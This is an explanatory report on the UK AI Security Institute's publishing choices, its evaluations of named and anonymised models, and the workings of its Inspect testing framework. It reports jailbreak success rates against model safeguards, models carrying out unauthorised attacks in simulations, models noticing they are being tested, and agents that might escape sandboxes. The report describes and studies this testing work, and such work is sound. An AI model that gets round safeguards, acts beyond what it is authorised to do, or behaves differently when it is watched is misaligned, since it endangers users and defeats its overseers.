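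The restrictions could still have contributed to the part of the 2024 gap that came after the vote. If staff stopped drafting and clearing posts in June, they would have had few to publish in July. Internal emails or dated drafts might show whether that happened, but the public listing cannot. This is also a single case, since the 2024 general election is the only one since AISI was founded, and the next may not come until 2029.

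Papers on arXiv do little to settle the question. A few searches turn up none by AISI staff from June to August 2024, but there may be some, since authors do not always give their affiliation in a searchable form. A paper's arXiv date can also be months later than its publication. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), for which AISI hosted the secretariat, came out on 17 May but did not reach arXiv until December.

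AISI's software record is much clearer. Its *Changelog* for Inspect lists eight releases between 29 May and 25 June 2024, all during the restricted weeks, and seven more between 14 July and 18 August. Some contained only bug fixes, but others added substantial features. The 15 June release let users run a model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the computer, and added a benchmark and an example based on a hacking exercise.

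AISI therefore kept publishing new work during the campaign, in a form that few voters would notice. This was consistent with the guidance, under which officials had to consider the audience and could continue planned technical development of existing websites. The reasoning about websites extends fairly easily to a software library. The changelog does not record who approved the releases, or whether anyone thought approval was necessary.

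The Predatory Bird Monitoring Scheme, a small public science project that studies the health of British birds of prey, divided its work in a similar way in 2017. It said it would post little news during the campaign and nothing on social media. But its science would continue as normal, and it still wanted to hear from anyone who found a dead bird, according to Full Fact's *Why has the predatory bird monitoring scheme gone to ground*.

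### A study of the election by civil servants

AISI also studied the 2024 election, surveying 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the vote about where they had found political information. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) combines that survey with experiments. Most of its authors were from AISI, and the others were from DSIT's AI policy directorate, the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic. The paper lists contact addresses at DSIT.

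The survey found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for political information. The abstract describes this as information relevant to people's electoral choice and places its use in the week before the vote. But the survey question covered the previous four weeks and asked about "UK current affairs or political issues", including the election. When asked separately which sources they had used to follow politics, only 9% of people chose chatbots, compared with 54% for television. The 13% figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how many voters used chatbots to help them choose a party.

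The experiments tested whether chatbots left people better or worse informed. In the main one, 1,147 participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They then researched two of these topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again.

Doing research increased participants' belief in true statements relative to false ones by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. That range is wider than the ±0.05 the authors had chosen in advance as negligible, so the experiment found no difference but could not rule out a small one. Participants using chatbots took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for those using search.

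In a test with another 1,711 people, researchers told some versions of GPT-4o to flatter users and agree with them, and others to argue for a randomly chosen side using only true information. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people believed.

Luettgau and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied one country, one election and short conversations with a few models, most of which lacked the web search that newer chatbots have. AISI added in its summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, that models were becoming more persuasive and that the pattern could change.

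The timing of the survey complied with the rule against one-off research on election issues, because fieldwork began after polling day. The rule may not have determined the date, since researchers who want to know what people did before a vote have good reason to wait until it is over. The questionnaire offered "Something else relevant to the forthcoming election" as an answer, which is a small hint that AISI may have drafted at least part of it for use before the vote. The authors give no dates for the experiments, but the main one cannot have started before 20 June 2024, when Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 model.

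A Civil Service ethics committee approved the experiments under reference number 00001, which suggests they were the first it had considered. The paper appeared in September 2025, 14 months after the vote, and AISI published its summary on the 30th. There is no sign that the election rules caused this delay, since they had lapsed long before and experiments with thousands of people take time to run and analyse.

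One result was politically delicate for a government department. Participants who researched a topic moved towards progressive views on it and away from conservative ones, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. The paper includes this result, but AISI left it out of its summary. The result was secondary and the summary was short, so the omission is weak evidence of political caution.

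## What may be published about a company's AI model?

Publishing the results of a test of a company's AI model can embarrass ministers, as a study of voters can. It can also reveal trade secrets, help criminals and annoy the company, whose cooperation AISI needs for its next test.

UK AISI's policy on publishing such results dates from 9 February 2024, three months after the institute launched, and takes up two sentences of its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). AISI aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests.

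Those two sentences leave a lot to judgement, because AISI did not define "sensitive" in them or explain who would choose the portion. Government social research has the opposite default of prompt publication.

### What AISI keeps back

Proprietary information covers what a company reveals about a product before release, and sometimes the product's existence. A rival could learn from a leaked score how good the next model is and roughly when to expect it. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes the institute's precautions. Staff use a code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-deployment exercise. AISI also divides staff into groups with named members, who see confidential material only if they need it for their work. A researcher may therefore not know what a colleague on another team has found, let alone be free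 to cite it.

A working jailbreak is an example of sensitive information. When AISI reported on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, it gave the success rate of "Known Attack #1" without describing the attack. Readers could judge how weak the safeguards were but could not copy the method. This secrecy gave only limited protection, because AISI had built the attack from a publicly known strategy. AISI also does not keep every technique secret. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a February 2026 post announcing "Boundary Point Jailbreaking", an automated way of breaking the best-defended systems.

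National security limits publication most in biology and chemistry. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, listed six areas of risk. One was "dual-use science", meaning scientific skills that could help someone develop either a medicine or a weapon. In a footnote, AISI ruled out giving any details of that work. It was much more open about hacking, describing its methods, its plans and a suite of more than 80 automated tests. The difference makes some sense, because a list of the best questions for testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon is also a partial guide to building one.

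AISI keeps its methods confidential mainly to stop companies gaming the tests, whereas the rule on proprietary information protects the companies. A developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, even by accident, which would raise the score without changing how dangerous the model is. The questions can also leak during testing, because AISI often has to send them to a model running on the company's own computers, which may record them. AISI has therefore argued that evaluators need "non-logging guarantees".

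### What voluntary access gives the companies

To test a model thoroughly, AISI needs much more access than an ordinary customer gets, and only the developer can provide it. AISI wants both the version the public will use and a "helpful only" version, which has not learned to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off, give the model extra training, and talk regularly to the company's testers.

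A company that disliked a report could therefore retaliate without complaining, by handing over its next model a week later or without the helpful-only version. AISI would struggle to prove the motive, because tight timetables are normal. UK AISI estimated that even its quickest automated tests took one to two weeks, including time to check and write up the results. Its most thorough tests could take several weeks.

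The testing of OpenAI's o1 shows how the terms of access limit what AISI can report. The two institutes tested an early version that had trouble using software tools and lacked some of the protections planned for release. AISI said it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. The public got a less conclusive report as a result, though there is no sign that OpenAI meant to obstruct the work.

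The companies also have reasons to cooperate. AISI can bring in government experts they could not easily hire, and being tested by a government makes them look responsible. OpenAI mentioned in its o1 system card, a document describing a model's safety testing, that both institutes had evaluated the model, but it did not include their results. In May 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs announced on LinkedIn that the US institute was testing GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Rozen and Godoy.

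AISI can also test some models without the developer's permission. An open-weight model is one whose developer has released the trained model itself, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. In July 2026 AISI named two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and estimated that their hacking ability was four to seven months behind that of the best closed models.

Agreements with developers partly determine what an institute may publish. UK AISI lists a research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind from December 2025, and a collaboration with Microsoft from May 2026 on societal resilience and on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Its short descriptions give the subjects of the work but not the terms for publishing it.

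AISI shared its initial findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Anthropic and on o1 with OpenAI before the companies released the models. Sharing findings early lets a company fix problems in the model and point out mistakes in the findings. The company can also argue for softer wording, though seeing the findings early doesn't in itself give it a veto.

### From colour names to named models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) carried out its first published tests in April 2024, according to its fourth progress report. It tested five models that the public was already using, which *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* calls Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

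The best of the models solved more than half of 83 hacking challenges written for high-school students, but made little progress on 12 written for university students. Most did about as well as human experts on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions, although the experts could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. The models called Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of software tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and none of the longer tasks.

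AISI also asked four of the models harmful questions. Green answered up to 28% of the private ones when AISI made no attempt to trick it. Under AISI's attacks, every model complied with nearly all the questions at least once in five tries. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* put the compliance rate under attack at 90–100%.

Readers could compare the models, which were identified only by colour, but could not act on the comparison. A school choosing a chatbot for its pupils, for example, did not know which model was Green, although Green's developer did because AISI gave each company detailed findings about its own product. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that it was also unclear whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

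AISI did not explain why it identified the models by colour instead of name. It was almost certainly not protecting unreleased products, since all five models were public. It may have wanted to stay on good terms with the developers, or to avoid ranking models with methods that were still new.

*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a joint report by US AISI and UK AISI, names the model the institutes tested. It appeared on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released that model. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. According to the report's summary, the model solved 36% of UK AISI's "apprentice"-level hacking tasks, compared with 29% for the best older model. It also completed 66% of UK AISI's software engineering tasks, compared with 64%.

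The results on safeguards were much less favourable. Known Attack #1, which AISI had developed for the previous version of the model and did not adapt, worked on 77.8% of harmful questions from a public test at the first try and on 97.8% within five tries. Another attack targeted the model when it was working as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks. This attack raised the share of harmful tasks the model complied with from 12.9% to 84.4%. AISI also acknowledged that it had not run some software tasks the intended number of times and may have counted some technical faults as failures by the model.

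The joint report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) came out on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released the model. In US AISI's tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best older model. In UK AISI's tests, it solved 46% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, the same as the best older model, but scored 50% on software engineering, compared with 67% for the best older model. The report included no results on safeguards, perhaps because the version tested lacked some of its protections.

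AISI withheld its biology results from both reports, saying only that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". The US institute published biology results for both models, but used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. AISI had written many of its own questions in private and chosen them for their relevance to security.

AISI had still published performance tests for only these two models when Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* appeared, some time after the institute changed its name in February 2025. In November 2025, AISI also named three Claude models in a post on whether models act against their users' or developers' intentions. It had tested a pre-release version of one of them, Opus 4.5.

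The AI Security Institute (AISI) went back to keeping models anonymous in its Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. It combined its results into charts, many of them showing the best score so far, and said it did not aim to compare particular models or developers. Models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. On software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, it had risen from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. Non-experts who used AI to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable set, compared with people who had only the internet.

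In the same report, AISI said it had found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. One took an expert 10 minutes to find, while another, for a model released six months later, took more than seven hours. AISI said such differences usually reflected how much effort a company had put into its defences. In its press release, the UK government praised "huge strides" but acknowledged that protection "still varies across companies". The public therefore learned that some companies protected their models much better than others, but not which ones. AISI also withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

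Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from general release because of its hacking ability. Within two weeks, UK AISI had published its own findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges. It also took over a simulated company network in 3 out of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

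That simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human professional about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*. AISI cautioned that the network had no active defenders or security monitoring.

AISI published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 around the end of April and found that it was the second model to complete one of these simulations. By mid-May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and another simulation, which no model had previously solved, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

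The new results soon made the trends report out of date. AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later far exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

| Report | Models named? | AISI's main hacking result | AISI's biology results |
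|---|---|---|---|
| First results, May 2024 | No | More than half of high-school challenges | Published |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Yes | 36% of apprentice-level tasks | Withheld |
| o1, December 2024 | Yes | 46% of apprentice-level tasks | Withheld |
| Trends report, December 2025 | No | 50% of apprentice-level tasks | Published |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | 73% of expert-level tasks | Not part of this evaluation |
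| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Yes | Second model to complete a full simulated attack | Not part of this evaluation |

AISI changed its tests over these two years, so the percentages do not form a single series. The other columns show that in these six reports, AISI published either its biology results or the names of the models, but never both. That would be a sensible rule if AISI mainly worried about telling someone who wanted to poison people which model to use. However, AISI does not seem to have stated such a rule, and six reports are a small sample.

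Other evaluators have made a different choice. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. It then reported that the model outscored every human expert on its tests of biological knowledge. AISI may have more reason to be careful, because it works with national security experts and a hostile reader could learn more from its choice of questions.

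AISI was probably more willing to name models in 2026 partly because the risk in question was hacking. Companies that are warned about hacking can patch their software and secure their networks, whereas the public can do much less with a warning about biological risks. Anthropic had also made alarming claims about Mythos Preview, so the government had good reason to offer an independent view.

### How good are the reasons for withholding?

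The risk of misuse clearly justifies keeping working attacks and dangerous test questions private, but it is a weaker reason for withholding scores. For example, AISI published an attack's success rate in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet report without publishing the attack.

Naming the models with the weakest safeguards is a harder case, because it could help attackers as well as customers. But AISI found that some recent systems were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks already widely available. An attacker can find these weaknesses by trying a few jailbreaks, which most customers will never do. Naming these systems would therefore probably help customers more than attackers, provided the developer had some time to respond first. Security researchers already handle software flaws in roughly this way, and in September 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published a post on adapting the practice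 to AI safeguards.

Gaming is an excellent reason for hiding test questions, and not much of a reason for hiding last year's results.

AISI's need for continued access is a more awkward reason, since it gives the companies some influence over what the public learns about them. So far, AISI seems able to publish fairly critical findings without losing access. After it reported that people could routinely get around Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, Anthropic still let it test an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 and then Mythos Preview. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It is too early to know whether that finding will affect its access. The evidence is also one-sided, because AISI may have held back the results most likely to cause a dispute.

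Disclosure has had some visible benefits. When sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the abilities of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* checked the accusation against the public evidence. AISI's findings also gave journalists something to compare with the company's account. Quinn stressed that AISI could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, an important limit that a company promoting a powerful product has less reason to emphasise.

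Naming the model in published results also puts pressure on its developer. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argues that the joint report's results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet revealed "significant shortcomings". The group could not have criticised the developer of the Green model in this way, because that model's real name was not published.

But people can easily misread a result that names the model. The two institutes had tuned the software around the model to suit the Claude models, so some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over its rivals may have come from the test set-up. They warned readers that the comparison was neither reliable nor an endorsement, but a newspaper ranking the models would probably leave out that warning.

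Redaction can mislead readers too, even when a report's conclusion is right. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model poses little risk, mainly because it is not capable enough to do serious harm. The full report includes examples of the developer failing to notice when the model misbehaved, but the public version leaves them out.

Someone who read only the public version would reach the right conclusion about the overall risk but have too much confidence in the developer's monitoring. That overconfidence would matter more as models become more capable, because their safety depends increasingly on safeguards.

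As a compromise, outside reviewers could see everything and publish their overall judgement without the dangerous details. UK AISI described a similar plan in May 2024, when it said it was building an external panel to review future publications, alongside "internal scrutiny from AISI research directors and government experts". That phrase is one of the few public clues about who checks AISI's work before publication. A panel would be most useful if its members could see the withheld results and say publicly whether they change the published conclusions.

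### Asking for the rest

People can ask for unpublished results under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which applies to AISI because it is part of a government department. The department normally has 20 working days to reply. It can refuse if an exemption applies, or if finding the information would cost more than £600, which the rules treat as 24 hours of work.

Most of the exemptions require a public interest test, under which the department has to release the information unless the public interest in withholding it is greater. Several of the exemptions could apply to a model evaluation.

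| Section of the Act | What it protects | What it might cover at AISI | Public interest test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 and 22A | Material awaiting publication, and continuing research | Draft papers and their data | Yes |
| 23 | Information from or about the security bodies | Joint work with GCHQ, including its National Cyber Security Centre | No |
| 24 | National security | Results on weapons or hacking | Yes |
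| 27 | Relations with other countries | Results the US institute shared | Yes |
| 31 and 38 | Crime prevention, and health and safety | Working jailbreaks | Yes |
| 35 and 36 | Policy-making and frank internal advice | Emails about whether to publish a result | Yes |
| 41 | Information given in confidence | A company's description of an unreleased model | Not in the Act, but the law of confidence has a similar one |
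| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Results that could damage a developer's sales | Yes |

Section 41 covers only information that the department obtained from someone else, such as a developer's technical notes. It may not cover AISI's own test scores, because AISI's staff produced them, although they needed the company's model to do so. To withhold the scores, the department might have to rely on section 43 and show that releasing them would probably harm somebody's commercial interests.

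If someone asked for the names of the five models from May 2024, the department could argue that naming them would harm the developers or make companies less willing to cooperate. That argument would have been reasonable at the time, but it is weaker now because the models are at least two and a half years old and AISI has since published unflattering results about models it named.

A request for AISI's biology results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be much less likely to succeed. The department could cite section 24, and also section 23 if one of the security bodies had supplied any of the material. The department would still have to consider releasing part of the information, such as an overall score without the questions.

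If the request concerned an unannounced model, the department might be able to refuse to confirm or deny that it held any relevant information. Several of the exemptions allow this when the answer would itself reveal something protected, such as the model's existence.

Anyone unhappy with a refusal can ask the department to review it, then complain to the Information Commissioner, and then appeal to a tribunal. A minister can sign a certificate stating that the national security exemption is needed. The tribunal can overturn the certificate only if the minister had no reasonable grounds for signing it.

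## How does Inspect work, and what was released?

AISI keeps many of its test questions private, but it gives away Inspect, the software that runs them on models. Inspect is a framework that supplies the parts nearly every evaluation needs, such as code for calling a model, running its commands safely and scoring its answers. Researchers write only what is specific to their own test. AISI runs many of its evaluations of leading models on Inspect, so anyone who reads the code can learn a good deal about how AISI conducts them.

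### Why shared test code matters

Suppose two teams test the same model on the same 100 arithmetic questions, each with code it wrote itself. One reports a score of 60% and the other 90%. The gap could come from the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts or the way the code marks answers, and neither team can tell which without reading the other's code.

The choice of marking rule alone can make a large difference to a model's score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scorers* describes several ready-made rules. If the right answer is 42, three of them mark a model's reply as follows.

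| Model's reply | `exact()`: the whole reply must equal the answer | `match()`: the reply must end with the answer | `includes()`: the answer must appear somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| "42" | Right | Right | Right |
| "The answer is 42" | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "It is 42 or 43" | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Each rule suits some tests. The trouble starts when a team publishes a percentage without saying which rule it used.

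In November 2024, Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had kept their test code to themselves, so they duplicated each other's work and nobody outside reviewed it. They also lacked shared standards of measurement.

UK government officials said in the press release for Inspect, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), that the software would allow "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". That was optimistic, because two teams using Inspect can still choose different prompts and marking rules. But each choice is now a line or two of code in a familiar format, and Inspect records it when the test runs, so a second team can copy it or object to it.

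### A test in six lines

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation describes every test as a "task" with three parts. The dataset is a list of samples, which normally have an input (the prompt) and a target (the right answer or grading guidance). The solver produces an answer to each sample, and the scorer compares that answer with the target.

One example in the documentation tests whether a model gives sound advice on computer security. A question in the dataset asks which attributes to set on cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser, and the target is "secure samesite and httponly". Another asks how to store passwords, and the target is a strong hashing algorithm with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt. Apart from some import lines and the text of one instruction, this is the whole test:

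```python
@task
def security_guide():
    return Task(
        dataset=example_dataset("security_guide"),
        solver=[system_message(SYSTEM_MESSAGE), generate()],
        scorer=model_graded_fact())
```

A researcher saves it in a file and runs it with one command:

```bash
inspect eval security_guide.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna
```

The researcher can name a different model as the grader with the `--model-role` option. If the grader is one of Google's Gemini models, Inspect does the following:

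1. It loads the questions and targets.
2. For each question, `system_message()` adds a standing instruction to answer briefly, as a security expert would. `generate()` sends the instruction and the question to the OpenAI model and stores the reply.
3. `model_graded_fact()` passes the reply and the target to the Google model, which judges whether the reply contains the right fact. A plain text comparison would be unreliable here, because there are many correct ways to word the advice.
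4. It counts each correct answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, averages them, and writes the results to a log.

To test another company's model, the researcher changes only the model's name in the command. Inspect has built-in support for more than 20 providers and can run open-weight models on the researcher's own machines.

If the researcher leaves out the grader option, which is easy to do, the model under test grades its own answers. Two models given the same test would then have different graders, and the higher score might only reflect more lenient grading.

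Specifying one grader for everyone removes that problem, but the grader can still make mistakes. Inspect therefore lets several models grade the same answers and calculates how much they agree. According to its blog listing, UK AISI also published a statistical method in mid-2025 for assessing how reliable such graders are.

Solvers can do more than ask a question once. An earlier version of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* home page had an example that tests whether models can work out what other people believe. Its solver tells the model to reason step by step, collects an answer, and makes the model criticise and revise it. These extra steps could raise the score without any change in the model, so teams have to compare solvers as well as questions.

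### Tools and sandboxes

The most elaborate solvers run the model as an agent. The researcher gives the model tools, which are functions it can request. When it requests one, Inspect runs the function and sends back the result as a new message. The model uses the result to generate its next response, and the cycle continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

In a small example from the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* guide, a researcher puts a file called bar.txt in a folder and asks a model whether it is there. The model cannot see the folder, so it calls a tool named `list_files()`, gets back the name bar.txt and answers the question.

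The target is "Yes" and the scorer is `includes()`, which ignores capital letters by default, so a model that replied "I can't say yes or no" would also be marked correct. This hardly matters in a demonstration, but it would inflate the score in a real evaluation.

Listing files is harmless, but an agent with a general command line could delete files or attack other computers, so researchers run its commands in a sandbox. In this example, the researcher writes `sandbox="docker"`, and the tool's commands run inside a container, a sealed-off system created by the program Docker. Each sample gets its own container, so files left from one attempt cannot affect the next.

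Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives security as one reason for this design, since everything that happens inside the sandbox starts with a command from Inspect. It also acknowledges that agents might one day try to attack Inspect's code from inside the sandbox.

How well a sandbox contains a model depends heavily on how the researcher sets it up. Inspect's default Docker configuration blocks all network access. A custom configuration replaces the default entirely, including this block, so Docker allows outgoing internet connections unless the researcher turns them off. Some tools, such as web search, run outside the sandbox and can reach the internet anyway. According to the documentation, a capable model may also gain full administrator rights inside its container.

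A more realistic example is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a secret string hidden on a computer. In the documentation's version, the model can use a command line and Python, has up to three attempts to submit an answer, and must stop after 30 messages. The scorer checks whether the secret string appears in the submission.

Those limits affect scores, because an agent that would have found the flag on its fortieth message gets the same score as one that had no idea where to start. AISI found in mid-2026 that raising its limits on computing power changed how capable agents appeared and how fast they seemed to be improving. Two teams can use the same challenges, model and scorer and still get different results because one let the agent work for longer.

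### How precise is a score of 0.80?

Suppose the security test has 100 questions and a model gets 80 of them right. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.80 and a standard error, which estimates how much the score would typically vary if the researcher had picked a different 100 questions of the same kind. For answers that are either right or wrong, the calculation is roughly:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of questions) = √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100) = 0.04

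A common rule of thumb is to go two standard errors either way, which gives a range of 0.72 to 0.88. For right-or-wrong answers, the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval instead, because it never goes below 0 or above 1 and works better with small samples. Here it gives 0.71 to 0.87.

If another model scored 0.84 on the same test, the two ranges would overlap heavily. The researcher could compare the models question by question, which is often more precise, or write more questions. Adding questions improves precision slowly, since halving the standard error to 0.02 would take 400 questions in total.

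Models often answer the same question differently, so researchers commonly run a test several times, which takes much less work than writing new questions. Each run through the dataset is an "epoch" in Inspect. Five epochs of 100 questions produce 500 answers, but treating these as answers to 500 separate questions in the formula would give a misleadingly small standard error of 0.018.

Asking 100 questions five times each still tests only 100 questions. If the questions happen to be unusually easy, they are just as easy the fifth time. Inspect therefore averages the five marks for each question by default and calculates the standard error from the 100 averages.

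Repeats still help a little. For example, suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has an even chance on each of the other 40, so its expected score is 0.80.

| What the researcher runs | Typical standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 questions, once | 0.040 |
| 100 questions, five times | 0.028 |
| 100 questions, an unlimited number of times | 0.024 |
| 500 different questions, once | 0.018 |

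Repeating the test reduces random variation in the model's answers, but not in the choice of questions. Users can switch off the averaging in Inspect, but it would then treat the 500 answers as if they were independent and report too small an error. The log records that setting, so a careful reader can spot the problem.

Different questions can overlap too. If ten questions concern the same passage, a model that misunderstands it may get all ten wrong. Inspect can allow for this with a "clustered" standard error, but the researcher has to specify which questions belong together.

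Researchers also have to decide how to summarise the repeats. If a model solves a task half the time, its average is 0.5. Its chance of at least one success in three independent tries is 0.875, and its chance of succeeding all three times is 0.125. Inspect can report any of these. The chance of at least one success is usually the right figure for a jailbreak, since an attacker can keep trying. AISI used a measure of this kind when it reported attacks that worked "within five tries". A company relying on a model for routine work would care more about the chance that it succeeds every time.

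### What another team can check

Inspect writes a log for every task it runs, even if the run fails halfway. The UK AI Security Institute describes the log's contents in its *Log Files* guide and its technical reference, *inspect_ai.log*. Another team with the log can answer most of the questions that a published percentage leaves unanswered.

| What the second team wants to know | What the log contains |
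|---|---|
| Was it the same test? | The version of the code and software packages, the dataset and the ID of each question |
| Were the conditions the same? | The model, its settings, the solver, the grader, the limits and the number of repeats |
| Did every question count? | How many samples finished, which ones failed, and any limit that stopped them |
| Was the marking fair? | Each prompt, reply, target and score, and the agent's full sequence of actions |
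| Did anyone change the results? | Edits to scores, with the author, date and reason |

A second team could read the 20 answers marked wrong for the model that got 80 out of 100 and find that the grader had rejected five correct ones because of their wording. If the team corrected those scores, Inspect would recalculate the accuracy as 0.85 and keep the original scores in the history. The team could also apply a different scorer to the saved answers without paying to run the model again.

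The log has some gaps. If the first team had changed its code without saving the changes in version control, the log records that there were changes but not what they were. The edit history covers only edits made with Inspect's own editing functions, and the documentation explains how to alter a log directly and save it again, so a dishonest team could change a score without leaving a trace. An outside team can check how AISI marked an unreleased model's answers, but cannot rerun the test without access to that model.

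The second team also faces a security risk, because when Inspect restarts an unfinished test from its log, it runs code named in that log. AISI warns users to restart tests only from logs they trust.

The larger obstacle is that a full log normally contains the questions and their answers. Publishing these does little harm for a public benchmark, a standard test that anyone can download, but it would give away a held-out test. AISI is therefore least able to share logs for the results that outsiders would most like to check, such as those on biological weapons.

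### From April 2024 to the Engineering Playbook

AISI released Inspect first and then added ready-made tests, safer environments and tools for reading the results.

| Date | Release | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2024, announced on 10 May | Inspect | The framework for writing and running tests |
| 13 November 2024 | Inspect Evals | Ready-made versions of public benchmarks |
| 7 August 2025 | Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit | Three kinds of sandbox and a guide to choosing one |
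| 7 September 2025 (first package) | Inspect Scout | Software for analysing transcripts |
| 18 June 2026 | Engineering Playbook | A guide to the infrastructure around the tests |

Official sources give different release dates for Inspect. AISI's blog listing dates it to 21 April 2024, and Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), from a European Commission website, also gives April. But the government announced in a press release on 10 May that Inspect was "available from today", and AISI has given May as the date in later posts.

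piwheels' *inspect ai*, a page on a site that prepares Python software for small computers, lists version 0.3.2 on 21 April and five more by 7 May, so anyone who knew about Inspect could install it nearly three weeks before the government announced it. It also lists two versions from 3 April that AISI later withdrew and may have published only to reserve the name.

So 21 April is the better date for the release, and 10 May is the better date for the public launch. Michelle Donelan said in the press release that she had "cleared" Inspect to be open sourced, but she did not say whether she had done so before the April upload.

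**Inspect Evals** is a collection of well-known tests that researchers can use without having to rebuild them. AISI developed it with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. It began with dozens of benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity, and now has more than 200. Some of the first benchmarks tested agents. These had been slow and complicated to set up, but Allaire wrote that people could now run them on any model with a single command.

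**The Sandboxing Toolkit** came more than a year after Inspect first supported sandboxes. AISI had found that other products could be too restrictive. Some ran Python code securely but blocked the agent from accessing files or the internet. The toolkit offers Docker for simple set-ups, Kubernetes for large networks of containers, and Proxmox for high-risk tests. Proxmox runs complete virtual machines, which are harder to escape than containers.

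An accompanying guide helps teams decide how much isolation they need on three separate dimensions: which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and what the model can reach over a network. The cookie and password questions need almost no isolation because the model only writes text, while a test of whether an agent can break out of its sandbox needs a great deal.

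**Inspect Scout** helps researchers see why a model passed or failed. If an agent fails 20 tasks out of 100, the score alone does not show whether the tasks were too hard, the model refused, or a tool was missing. Scout searches thousands of transcripts for signs of each. It can also look for evidence that a model detected that it was being tested and might have behaved differently because of it.

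The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a post from early 2026, sets out seven steps for analysing transcripts. One is to check a sample of Scout's findings against correct answers or human judgement before relying on the rest. AISI built Scout with Meridian Labs, the organisation Allaire founded, and CAISI helped shape some of its features, according to NIST. Scout's package page, *Transcript Analysis for AI Agents*, dates the first version to September 2025.

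AISI has continued to add tools since the Playbook. In the summer or early autumn of 2026 it released optstop, which keeps running a test where the estimate is still uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. In October it released Transect, which helps people follow an agent's work through a long transcript.

### The licence and the code

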